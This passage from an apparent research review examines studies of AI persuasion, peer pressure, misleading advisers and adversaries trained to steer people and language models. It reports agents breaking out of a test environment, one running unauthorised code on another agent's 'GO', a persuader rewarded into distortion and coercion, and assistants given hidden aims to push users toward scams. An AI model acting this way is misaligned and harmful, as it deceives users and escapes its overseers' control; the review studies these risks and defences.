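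Refusing questions about a secret may not protect it either. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models were given a secret word, asked not to reveal it, and then told to write stories. One model whose word was "lighthouse" wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to check a great lens. Guesses between two possible words were right about 78% of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 50% by chance. AIDG would not detect this kind of leak, because its holders only answer a seeker.

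No person played AREG, AIDG or the larger tournament. People only checked transcripts and labelled replies, so these games can't show whether a person would keep more of the money or guard a secret better than the models did.

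## Partners who argue a model out of a right answer

A persuader can also target a model's answers to factual questions. Researchers ask a model a question with a known answer, have another agent argue for a wrong one, and then ask again. They score the answers against a key, which avoids the problems of model judges. But these tests measure only a small part of social performance, the answers a model gives under social pressure. A model that kept its right answer would get the same score even if it had insulted its partner or leaked a secret.

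*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the simplest scores. The persuader's score is the share of facts on which the listener ends up giving the false answer, and the listener's resistance is one minus that share. A model that never changes its answer therefore has perfect resistance, like a script that declines every request in the $100 game. But in a quiz the partner is sometimes right, and a model that never yields also rejects good corrections.

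### What listening gains and costs

In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), nine models answered multiple-choice questions and then faced three rounds of argument for either the right answer or a wrong one. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, GPT-4o got 55.9% right on its own, 93.5% after arguments for the right answer and 27.3% after arguments for a wrong one.

The paper describes the last figure, 27.3%, as the share of cases in which GPT-4o kept its correct answer, but it is the accuracy over all questions. GPT-4o first answered 55.9% of the questions correctly. It abandoned 51.1% of those right answers and kept 48.9%, which left it correct on 27.3% of all questions. It also gave up 85.3% of its wrong answers when the partner argued for the right one. So GPT-4o yielded more often when it should, though this may be partly because it was less confident about the questions it had got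 wrong.

Yielding this much helps GPT-4o only if enough of its partners are right. If a share *q* of them argue for the right answer and the rest for a wrong one, its expected accuracy is 27.3 + 66.2*q*%. If it ignored everyone, its accuracy would stay at 55.9%, so it gains from listening only when more than about 43% of its partners are right. With an adversary, *q* is zero and accuracy falls by 28.5 points. The whole drop counts as regret, because GPT-4o could have avoided it by keeping its first answer.

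### Persuaders trained to win

In most of these tests, the persuader is an ordinary model instructed to argue for a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning can produce a more effective persuader. The persuader writes an argument, the listener answers again, and the persuader gets a reward if the listener has given up the correct answer, whether or not the argument is true. Over many attempts, successful arguments become more common.

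*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for the outcome of its persuasion finds shortcuts that work, including distortion and coercion. The researchers tried to prevent this by training the model on 200 cases of acceptable persuasion before reinforcement learning on 921 other cases. The good examples helped at first, but the model soon went back to the shortcuts.

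Testing against a persuader that argues fairly, or lies without much skill, therefore covers only the milder tactics a counterpart might use. Training the persuader might lower the listener's score further, but it is less certain by how much, since the model that Sadab and colleagues trained for the $100 game barely improved as a persuader.

That model also became much easier to persuade. Similarly, the training in the persuasion study could make a persuader worse at detecting fabricated claims. Practice at persuading may weaken a model's own defences, at least with some training methods.

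Results also vary with which models are paired. In one experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 had a large effect on Gemma 4-31B, an open Google model (0.67 on the study's scale), while Grok 4.20 had none. In another, the measured effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini was exactly zero with several persuaders. The standard errors were also zero, so the outcome apparently never varied. The models may have resisted completely, or the task may have left the persuaders nothing to change. Neither result is much evidence of how a stronger persuader would do.

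### A quiz with agreeable and disagreeable peers

In everyday use, a model may get input from several agents and have to guess how reliable each one is. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a test of this with 3,000 multiple-choice questions on reasoning, knowledge, common sense and creativity.

The model first answers each question alone. It then gets the question again, along with its peers' answers and a record of earlier quiz rounds. The peers are scripted, and each one's answer depends on the model's first answer.

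| Peer's behaviour | If the model was right | If the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Repeats the right answer | Repeats the model's wrong answer |
| Hard opposition | Gives the most plausible wrong answer | Gives a different, plausible wrong answer |
| Easy opposition | Gives the least plausible wrong answer | Gives the right answer |

The level of rapport depends on how often the peers agreed with the model in earlier rounds, from never at 0% to always at 100%. Song and colleagues first called this "trust", then changed it to "rapport" in the revised version. "Rapport" is the better word because peers gain it by agreeing with the model, whether or not the model was right.

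Rapport made the model easier to mislead. These are the percentages of right answers that Qwen2.5-14B kept:

| Peers' behaviour | No rapport | Full rapport |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Hard opposition | 67.5 | 54.0 |
| Easy opposition | 73.6 | 51.2 |

With full rapport, the model gave up about half of its right answers, even when its peers proposed the least plausible alternative. Rapport also made the model more likely to accept corrections, but this effect was much smaller. When the model was wrong and its peers gave the right answer, it switched to that answer 67.1% of the time without rapport and 72.5% with full rapport. An adversary could exploit the effect of rapport by agreeing with the model for several rounds before arguing for a wrong answer.

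A model's final accuracy depends on how many right answers it keeps and how many wrong ones it corrects. Suppose a model working alone gets 60 of 100 questions right, then keeps 70% of those answers and corrects 30% of the 40 wrong ones. It ends with 42 + 12 = 54 right answers. Song and colleagues found that models usually lost more right answers than they gained.

The design makes such a loss likely. Each peer picks one of the three behaviours at random, so it gives the right answer only a third of the time. The models usually got more than half of the questions right alone, so their peers were usually less accurate than they were. A model that ignored its peers would have had no loss. A large loss in KAIROS is therefore evidence of misplaced trust, but a small one doesn't show that a model makes good use of its peers.

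Larger models were better at keeping their right answers. In the first version of the study, Qwen2.5 models kept 67% of them at 3 billion parameters and 74% at 14 billion. The revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models*, adds bigger models and finds the same pattern. Models with up to 32 billion parameters lost 5.7% of their accuracy among peers, compared with 3.6% for larger ones. A prompt that encouraged the model to be confident and think for itself removed the loss in the larger models but raised it to 11.3% in the smaller ones.

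*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of legal decisions, cites earlier work that also found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. However, reasoning models still give in to a hostile majority.

### Outnumbered by hostile peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a "representative agent", a model that reads the opinions of five peers and then makes the final decision for a user. Some peers answer honestly, while hostile ones have instructions to argue for one particular wrong answer, inventing sources if necessary. The tested models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-14B, are old and far weaker than today's best.

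With five honest peers, the representative usually did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models also withstood one or two hostile peers. When a majority (three of the five) were hostile, their accuracy fell sharply, and when all five were, Gemma3-12B's accuracy fell below 10%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, showed the same pattern when it was the representative.

Ko and colleagues compare this to Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, in which people often agreed with a majority that was wrong. But they didn't test people, so their study can't show whether models conform more than people do.

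The instructions also encouraged conformity by telling the representative to combine the views of all the agents and choose an answer based on the other agents' responses, without explaining its choice. A program that only counted votes would follow the same pattern: it would stay correct with two hostile peers and fail with three. In one example where the representative was asked to explain its answer, it cited the majority. Part of the collapse may therefore come from following the instructions too literally, and a prompt that asked the model to solve the problem first might reduce it.

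A weak representative lost more accuracy when its hostile peers were more capable. Qwen2.5-7B lost more against three hostile copies of Qwen2.5-14B than against three of itself. In one case, it sided with a single hostile Qwen2.5-14B against four honest peers who had the right answer.

Factors other than capability also mattered. When Qwen2.5-14B was the representative, it tended to be more accurate against other hostile models, whether weaker or stronger, than against hostile copies of itself. Ko and colleagues suggest that arguments are more persuasive when they come from a model of the same family.

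A single hostile peer could also do more harm with a longer argument. On questions that contained enough information to determine the answer, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points when the hostile argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. A longer argument can include more false evidence, so length itself may not be the cause. Appeals to expertise or logic also lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the exam questions, but they did little extra harm to Qwen2.5-7B's.

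All these hostile peers were ordinary models given a prompt, and each gave its opinion only once. Ko and colleagues acknowledge that specially trained adversaries might argue better.

### Advice in the middle of a task

Bad advice can affect a model's actions as well as its quiz answers. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident from July 2026 in which internal OpenAI models broke out of a test environment. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems. When another wrote "GO" on their shared message board, the first agent took this as authorisation and ran unauthorised code.

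Robinson and colleagues tested how well six recent models handle advice in three practical tasks. In the first, an agent looked for a safe download of a pirated video game among real websites, some of which carried viruses. In the second, it chose among online listings that included a real scam. In the third, it chose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. GPT-5, as the adviser, had the right answer and instructions either to recommend it or to steer the agent away from it.

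On average, the agents succeeded in 71% of attempts without advice, 91% with a helpful adviser and 31% with a harmful one. Good advice raised the success rate by 20 points and bad advice lowered it by 40, so an agent that listens this readily does better than one that ignores all advice only if more than about two-thirds of its advisers are helpful.

Gemini 3.6 Flash lost the least to harmful advice, at 28 points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost the most, at 48. Losses also varied by task. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the coding tasks. These individual figures are rough, because there were only four website tasks and ten of each of the other kinds.

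Models' success without advice only weakly predicted their success with a harmful adviser, with a correlation of 0.28 across the 18 combinations of model and task. Robinson and colleagues conclude that vigilance, the ability to tell which advice to use, is largely separate from skill at the task. With so few combinations, a moderate link remains possible, but a high score on the task does not guarantee vigilance.

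The models could recognise bad advice when asked about it. Robinson and colleagues had them rate each recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step). Helpful advice averaged 0.54 and harmful advice −0.47. Like the agents in the car negotiations described earlier, they apparently had much of the judgement they needed but often failed to use it before acting.

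### Yielding only to good advice

Robinson and colleagues tried two ways to protect the agents. The first was a warning in the prompt that the suggestion could be helpful or manipulative. The second, which they call a vigilance harness, keeps the adviser's arguments away from the final decision.

The harness makes three separate calls to a model. One extracts the action that the adviser recommends. Another rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the advice. The third chooses an action independently. If the two actions differ, the harness compares λ, its estimate of how useful the adviser is, with τ, the agent's usual success rate at the task. It uses the adviser's action if λ is larger and the agent's own if τ is larger.

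This method is cautious even with helpful advice. λ starts at 0.5, and with the researchers' settings, a first rating of *v* changes it to 0.5 + *v*|*v*|/4. Helpful advice with the average rating of 0.54 therefore raises λ to only 0.57. If the agent usually succeeds 70% of the time, τ is 0.7 and the agent ignores the advice. Even a perfect rating raises λ to only 0.75. The shopping and coding tasks involve a single decision, so the adviser can't raise λ further with later advice.

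The next table shows average success rates, calculated from the changes that Robinson and colleagues report.

| Protection | Harmful adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the prompt | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |
| Ignoring all advice | 71% | 71% |

The harness prevented most of the harm, but it also removed 17 of the 20 points that agents gained from good advice. Agents with the harness performed much like agents with no adviser. Robinson and colleagues write that the harness largely retains the benefits of helpful advice, but these averages don't support that claim. A lower τ would let through more advice, both good and bad, and would make most sense when the agent knows little about the task.

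Training could in principle teach a model to tell misleading advice from helpful advice, as long as it practises with both. It can learn to reject advice if all its partners are misleading, or to give way if they are all helpful. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) describes training models to recognise persuasive tactics while keeping their correct answers, which addresses the part of the problem that involves misleading partners.

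Song and colleagues trained their models on a mixture of supportive and opposing peers. When the models learned by imitating correct answers, the share of wrong answers they corrected rose by about 7 percentage points, but the share of right answers they kept fell by 16 points. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct final answer worked better. The models corrected more of their mistakes and kept almost as many right answers as before training.

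Reinforcement learning brought only a small improvement when the peers were most misleading. With full rapport and hard opposition, Qwen2.5-14B kept 57.7% of its right answers after training, up from 54.0%. It also corrected 16.7% of its wrong answers, up from 13.9%, although the peers never gave it the right answer in this condition.

Models given the best version of the training averaged 65.6% alone and 60.7% among peers, a relative fall of 7.5%. Song and colleagues describe this fall as comparable to the untrained models' in one passage and worse in another. Either way, the training mainly helped models answer correctly, with or without peers, rather than withstand pressure. The models in these training experiments had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, but the far more capable models that Robinson and colleagues tested in 2026 still followed harmful advice much of the time.

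## An adversary trained to steer people, and the same method applied to language models

Most of the hostile peers and advisers in those tests were ordinary models following a prompt. An adversary can also study how its victim makes choices and practise on a simulation before they meet. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) built such adversaries to steer people in three simple computer tasks with no conversation. Other researchers later applied the same method to language models.

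### From recorded choices to a trained adversary

The method has four steps.

1. Record people doing the task under normal conditions, with no adversary.
2. Fit a recurrent neural network to the recordings. This type of network has a memory that it updates after every choice. From a person's choices so far and their results, it predicts the probability of each possible next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues call this network the learner model.
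3. Train the adversary by reinforcement learning against the learner model. The adversary controls what the simulated person sees or earns, and it gets a reward whenever the simulated person does what the researchers want. The learner model itself no longer changes.
4. Let the adversary face new people. The learner model now follows the real person's choices instead of making its own, and the adversary uses the learner model's memory to decide what to do next.

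The second step is needed because reinforcement learning takes far more practice than real people could provide, in this case hundreds of thousands of training steps. The learner models were small. According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, their memory had ten units in the first task, eight in the second and three in the third.

The recordings show only how people behave under normal conditions. The adversary may push the simulated person into situations that are rare in the recordings, where the learner model's predictions could be wrong. Adversaries would then do worse with people than in simulation, as they did in the first and third tasks. The results with people therefore probably understate what an adversary with a better model could do.

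### Twenty-five rewards for each option

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) devised the first task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. A person makes 100 choices between two options, which Dezfouli and colleagues showed as squares on a screen. After each choice, the person learns whether the chosen square earned a one-cent reward, but not whether the other square would have. The adversary tries to get the person to choose one of the squares, the target, as often as possible.

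The adversary must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials. Without this limit, it could easily steer choices toward the target by always rewarding that square and never the other. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether to assign a reward to each square. Once a square has been assigned 25 rewards, the software blocks any more. If a square has as many rewards left as there are trials, the software assigns it a reward on every remaining trial.

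Both squares thus carry the same number of rewards, and a person with no reason to prefer either would choose the target about half the time. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the learner model to recordings of 484 people and then tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time on average.

The adversary managed this through timing. A reward affects a person only if they choose the square that carries it. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of choosing the target. If the adversary puts a reward on the other square now, the person has only a 10% chance of finding it. If the adversary used up all 25 of the other square's rewards at such moments, the person would find 2.5 of them on average, compared with 12.5 if they chose each square half the time. Dezfouli and colleagues call using up rewards this way "burning" them.

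The researchers ran simulated games to see how the adversary used its budget. In one, it began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards and rewarded the target less often, which saved rewards for later and barely changed the person's preference. When the person tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often to bring them back.

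Another simulated person tended to try the other square, get nothing and return to the target on the next trial. So the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after each of these visits, when the person was about to return to the target.

The 70% figure measures influence over choices, not a drop in score. Choosing the target every time would earn exactly 25 rewards, and choosing by coin toss would earn 25 on average, so being steered to the target does not in itself lower a person's score. The same influence would be harmful in a task where the target was the worse option.

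### How much the right model of the victim matters

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward. They then swapped the two adversaries, using the learner model in place of real people. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the target.

| Adversary trained against | Tested on Q-learning | Tested on simulated people |
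|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 73.4 | 58.1 |
| The model of people | 55.2 | 76.4 |

Each adversary lost most of its influence when it faced a victim other than the one it was trained against. Dan and Loewenstein had found the same in their simulations. A sequence of rewards designed for Q-learning led it to the target 64% of the time, or 70% if the rewards could adapt to its choices. Sequences designed for a different model of choice led it there only 52–53% of the time.

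People, however, can be steered just as far without a neural network. Dan and Loewenstein turned their task into a competition where researchers submitted rules for placing the rewards. *Behind RaCaS* describes an entry that two researchers wrote by hand, on the theory that people are drawn to patterns they think they have worked out. The target gave rewards at regular intervals, which grew longer as the person kept choosing it. If the person switched to the other option, the pattern became less predictable for a while. The competition had 3,521 participants, and those who faced this rule chose the target 69.8% of the time.

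*Behind RaCaS* reports that this was the best result of any entry. Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025) names a different winner, based on a mathematical model of choice called CATIE, but is probably describing the part of the competition that used sequences fixed in advance.

Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary did about as well as the hand-written rule, so the 70% is not evidence that a trained adversary steers people better than a good psychologist could. The advantage of training is that the same procedure can be used for other tasks without a new theory for each.

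### Provoking mistakes

The second task tests self-control. Over 350 trials, people press the space bar when they see a common "go" symbol, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they see a rare "no-go" symbol, such as a blue triangle. Nine in ten symbols are "go", which leaves 35 "no-go" trials. The adversary is trained to cause as many mistakes as possible, but it controls only the order of the symbols.

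This adversary received no information about how the person was doing. It put more of the "no-go" symbols towards the end, when people were more likely to press by mistake, but still spread them out, because a cluster would have made people more careful. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

An increase of 2.2 errors in 350 trials is small, though statistically significant. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the researchers excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, and the adversary may have pushed some people over that limit.

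In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues analysed these two kinds of task with even smaller networks to study how adversarial rewards affect people's preferences. They looked for fixed points, the preferences at which a network settles if the same thing keeps happening. In the choice task, the fixed point for an option that was never rewarded was −0.24 under ordinary rewards and 1.11 under adversarial ones. If these numbers are log-odds, as the paper's units suggest, the chance of choosing the option rose from 44% to 75%, so people would keep returning to it after it had stopped giving rewards.

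George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes a person's whole pattern of preferences instead of influencing one choice at a time. That may be right, but networks this small could also differ just because they were fitted to data from different reward sequences, even if people learned the same way in both.

In the same study, 36% of people resisted the manipulation, and a person's preferences beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be (a correlation of −0.60). On this basis, the paper proposes an audit in which an inspector fits a small network to a user's records and flags unusual changes in preference as a sign of manipulation.

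The negative correlation between people's starting preference and their susceptibility may be partly an artefact. If susceptibility is measured as the change from the starting preference, people who start low have more room to rise. The correlation would then be negative even if starting and final preferences were unrelated, and a line fitted to change against starting preference would have a slope of −1. George and colleagues report a slope of −0.86. Auditors would need to test the correlation on new users before relying on it to identify vulnerable people.

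### A ten-round trust game

The third task is the only one in which people knew they were dealing with another player. In the trust game, a person plays the investor and the adversary plays the trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units and sends any part of them, *x*, to the trustee. The experimenter triples this amount, and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled sum. Their earnings for the round are:

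investor: 20 − *x* + 3*rx*

trustee: 3*x*(1 − *r*)

Suppose the investor sends 10 and keeps 10. The trustee receives 30. If it returns a third of that, both players end the round with 20. If it returns nothing, the investor ends with 10 and the trustee with 30.

The investor gains from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of the amount received. An investor who never sends anything earns 200 over the ten rounds, whatever the trustee does. But each unit sent adds two units to the total that the players divide. If the investor sends all 20 each round and the trustee returns half, both earn 30 a round, or 300 over the game.

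Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that randomly returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. People generally sent more after a generous repayment. The researchers then trained two adversaries with the same five options. MAX was trained to maximize its own earnings, and FAIR was trained to equalize the two players' total earnings.

MAX needs to build trust and then exploit it. It started with high repayments and then cut them sharply, and it returned nothing in the last round, when there was no further investment to encourage. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75%. An invented example with three rounds shows why this works:

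| Round | Investor sends | Trustee returns | Investor earns | Trustee earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 75% of 12 = 9 | 25 | 3 |
| Middle | 16 | 25% of 48 = 12 | 16 | 36 |
| Last | 12 | 0% of 36 = 0 | 8 | 36 |
| Total | 32 | 21 | 49 | 75 |

The trustee gives up most of its earnings in the early round and gets far more back later. The investor ends up with 49, but would have had 60 by sending nothing.

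FAIR also repaid a lot early on, but for a different reason. If the investor sends less than 5, the two players can't earn the same amount, because the investor keeps more than 15 and the trustee gets at most 15. FAIR therefore had to encourage larger investments before it could balance the earnings. When an investor sent about 10, FAIR returned about 30%, close to the third that gives both players 20.

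In the tests, 209 people played with MAX and 155 with FAIR. MAX earned significantly more than FAIR or the random trustee, and FAIR produced a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than MAX or the random trustee. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

*Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used the same data for comparison, put MAX's earnings from people at 273 units. The investors earned less than MAX, but they may have done no worse than the 200 units they would have kept by sending nothing. Together, the players earn 200 units plus twice the total amount sent. With MAX taking 273, people ended above 200 if they sent more than 136.5 units in total, an average of about 14 of their 20 units per round. People did tend to invest heavily, so they may have lost little or nothing compared with sending nothing.

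In the terms used earlier for sellers, MAX is a highly capable rival, not a pure adversary, because it gets no reward for the investor's losses. FAIR is an adversary only in that it steers people without telling them. Both players earned a lot when FAIR was the trustee.

### The same method on four language models

Zhang and colleagues repeated the choice task and the trust game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3. All four models are now obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study is still the most direct comparison of how people and language models behave when facing trained adversaries.

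In their version of the choice task, the model plays a space explorer looking for gold coins on Planet X or Planet Y. Each prompt lists the model's earlier choices and their results. The researchers first recorded 200 runs of each model (100 for GPT-4) in which both planets gave a reward 25% of the time. They then built a separate learner model and adversary for each language model, with Planet X as the target and the same budget of 25 rewards per planet.

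| Tested party | Chose the target, ordinary rewards | Chose the target, adversary |
|---|---|---|
| People | about 50% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% |

GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3, the three models that the adversaries controlled almost completely, were also the most rigid. They explored briefly, settled on a planet once it had given a reward, and then rarely left it. After an unrewarded choice, people switched about 40 percentage points more often than these models did. GPT-4's 57% under ordinary rewards is an average of runs in which it nearly always chose Planet X and runs in which it nearly always chose Planet Y.

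A model like this is easy to steer because the adversary mainly has to ensure the target gives rewards first. A simple sequence with all the target's rewards at the start might have worked almost as well, but Zhang and colleagues did not test one. GPT-3.5 was harder to control because it started exploring again when the target's rewards ran out.

The models lost few rewards even when the adversary controlled nearly all their choices. A model that chooses the target 95 times out of 100 can miss at most five of the target's 25 rewards, so it earns at least 20. Any strategy earns 25 on average under ordinary rewards. The rate at which DeepSeek-V3 chose the target rose by 33 percentage points, but its score can't have fallen by more than about five rewards.

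The trust game produced almost the opposite ranking. GPT-3.5 did worst, because it kept investing heavily even when it got little back. The MAX adversary earned 377 units against it, compared with 273 against people. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-3.5 could have ended with more than 200 units only if it sent more than 188.5 of the 200 it was given, so it very probably lost money by taking part.

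GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 protected themselves by sending little. Their MAX adversaries had to make occasional high repayments to keep them sending, and earned less than the models did.

This caution reduced the models' earnings with better partners. The random trustee returned half of the tripled sum on average, so each unit sent brought back 1.5. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely sent more than 10 units, even after high repayments. An investor who sends 10 instead of 20 gives up an average of 5 units a round, or 50 over the game. With FAIR, these two models reduced their investments over time despite moderate repayments, and both sides earned less as a result, whereas people and FAIR both did well.

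Of the four models, Gemini 1.5 came closest to selective robustness, since it neither refused a useful partner nor let a greedy one take most of the gains. It earned 224 units with its MAX adversary, which earned 205. These totals imply that Gemini sent about 11.5 units a round and got back about 40% of the tripled sum, enough to make investing worthwhile. With FAIR, it sent more after the early high repayments, then settled at a moderate level.

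Gemini's result might also reflect a weak adversary. MAX had to learn from a simulation of Gemini, and a poor simulation would have made Gemini look resilient.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the whole method on current models. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) uses a two-option choice task without a trained adversary and lists trust games as future work. It also leaves open whether the models' choices are as deterministic as they appear or only look that way because of the formula used to describe them.

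*Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) tested five models, including the reasoning models o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, as investors in a ten-round trust game. The trustee was a program that returned a fixed percentage, so it could return little in every round but couldn't build trust and then betray it. We don't know how a model from late 2026 would do against MAX. It might recognise the trust game from its training data and recall that a selfish trustee returns nothing in the last round.

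### How fair the comparison is

Giving each victim its own adversary is reasonable if the aim is to estimate each victim's worst case. An adversary fitted to people might fail against GPT-4 because GPT-4 has different weaknesses, as happened when Dezfouli and colleagues swapped their adversaries. But the comparison is fair only if the adversaries are equally well fitted, and here the models were at a disadvantage.

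The adversary for people was fitted to 484 people and tested on 157 others, whereas GPT-4's adversary was fitted to 100 runs of GPT-4 and tested on GPT-4 again. An equivalent test for people would record one person many times and train an adversary for that person alone, which might well push the figure above 70%. A rigid model is also easier to predict, so its adversary trains on a more accurate simulation.

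People also earned real money and had to remember earlier results, while the models had no stake and could read the full history in the prompt. For the human baseline, Dan and Loewenstein had collected data from people facing reward sequences that researchers had planned in advance, whereas the models' baseline rewards were random. This could partly explain why people and models switched at different rates.

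It could also explain why people earned about one more reward than GPT-3.5 in the ordinary choice task. When both options pay at random with the same probability, every strategy earns the same on average, so the difference can't be due to GPT-3.5's choices.

Fitted adversaries can also beat opponents far more skilled than themselves, most clearly in the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, a program much stronger than the best human players. They had unlimited queries to a copy of KataGo's network and used less than 14% of the computing power used to train it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games by tricking KataGo into letting it capture a large ring of stones, yet it lost to amateurs. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three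 defences. The first was a version of KataGo whose developer had added examples of the attack to its training, but a new adversary still won 56% of games even when KataGo searched very deeply before each move. The second was nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn, and the resulting program lost 81% of games to another new adversary at a moderate search depth. The third, a different type of neural network, was also vulnerable to ring attacks. The defences usually stopped the attacks they had been trained on but not new variants, which people could handle easily.

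The ring attack also worked on other Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to use it. So an adversary trained against one victim is not always as specific to that victim as the adversaries in the choice task were. If many systems shared a weakness, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways, a single adversary would be dangerous to all of them.

### The same lies for people and models

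*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) came closer to giving people and language models the same adversary. In the experiment, 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After answering individually, team members saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team's score was the number of points it gave to those with the right answer.

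For the first ten rounds, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. In the last 15, it chose when to lie, using a model of how people's trust changes with a teammate's record. When it lied, it backed the team's most accurate player if that player was wrong. Unlike MAX, it was rewarded for harming the team.

The researchers tried two models of trust. Scores fell with the one based on a psychological theory, but the drop was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). The drop was larger and statistically significant with the other, a neural network fitted to the students' data. Teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had done considerable damage, and they did not learn to trust their best player more.

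Musaffar and colleagues then gave the same games to four language models. Each model saw who had been right in earlier rounds, the current answers and the team's chat, and divided the points itself. They withheld the questions because the models might have known the answers. The assistant's decisions had depended only on who was right and wrong, not on how the team divided its points, so the models could face the same lies as the students.

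All four models also scored significantly lower when the assistant was lying. Over the whole game, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini did slightly worse than the students, and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the largest drops, but mainly because they had scored highest in the honest rounds.

Some of the drop was unavoidable because the assistant was designed to be wrong whenever all three students were, so nobody could score in those rounds. In the honest rounds, a team whose students were all wrong could still have earned points by trusting the assistant. Separating this loss from misplaced trust would require the best attainable score for each round, which is full points if anyone was right and zero otherwise.

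The comparison also has a bias in each direction. The assistant's model of trust came from people, so it may have missed weaknesses that only language models have. But the language models read a chat between students whom the assistant had already misled, so they may have picked up some of the students' mistakes. The chat helped GPT-4o-mini overall, which suggests it contained useful signs of who knew the answer.

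The assistant could mislead the students only through its choice of answer. It couldn't flatter them, invent a source or explain away a mistake, and they couldn't question it. The trust game has the same limitation, because the investor can't offer to send 20 in return for a promise of half. In the choice and self-control tasks, people didn't know they had an opponent. Open conversation would give the person or agent being tested more ways to expose an adversary, but the adversary would also have many more ways to lie.

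## People in conversation with an AI that misleads them

Unlike the students in the trivia games, people in other trials talk freely with the AI, which can then argue, flatter and invent facts.

### Bad advice from a personal assistant

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss everyday decisions with an assistant running on GPT-4o. Some made three financial decisions, choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss drug and an online clothes shop. The others decided how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

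Each decision came with a written description of a user's situation and four options, one good and three harmful. When the options were products, one harmful option was probably a scam, one cost more than the user's budget, and one looked cheap but needed a subscription. For personal problems, the good option was to tackle the problem actively, and the harmful ones were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

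Participants rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns and then rated the options again. The researchers randomly gave each person one of three assistants. The neutral one was told to give unbiased help. The second had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points for leading the user to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. The third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and false urgency. The researchers also gave all three assistants the participant's personality traits.

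| Decisions | Assistant | Moved to a harmful option | Moved to the good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives different financial figures from the table for the neutral assistant (35.8%) and the one with a hidden aim (62.3%). The table's figures come from the results section and match the effect sizes reported there, so they are probably correct.

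The third column overstates the harm because it also counts people who switched from one harmful option to another. The manipulative assistants had a reason to cause such switches, since one harmful option earned them twice as many points as the others. The last column is a clearer measure, and it shows that people corrected a poor financial choice in about a third of cases with the neutral assistant and almost never with a manipulative one.

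Each group had only about 40 people, but the differences are too large to be chance. It is less certain that people would give in as easily with their own money. They were choosing for an imaginary user, and their pay didn't depend on what they chose. They earned 80 yuan for about an hour, plus a small bonus for good dialogue and finishing on time.

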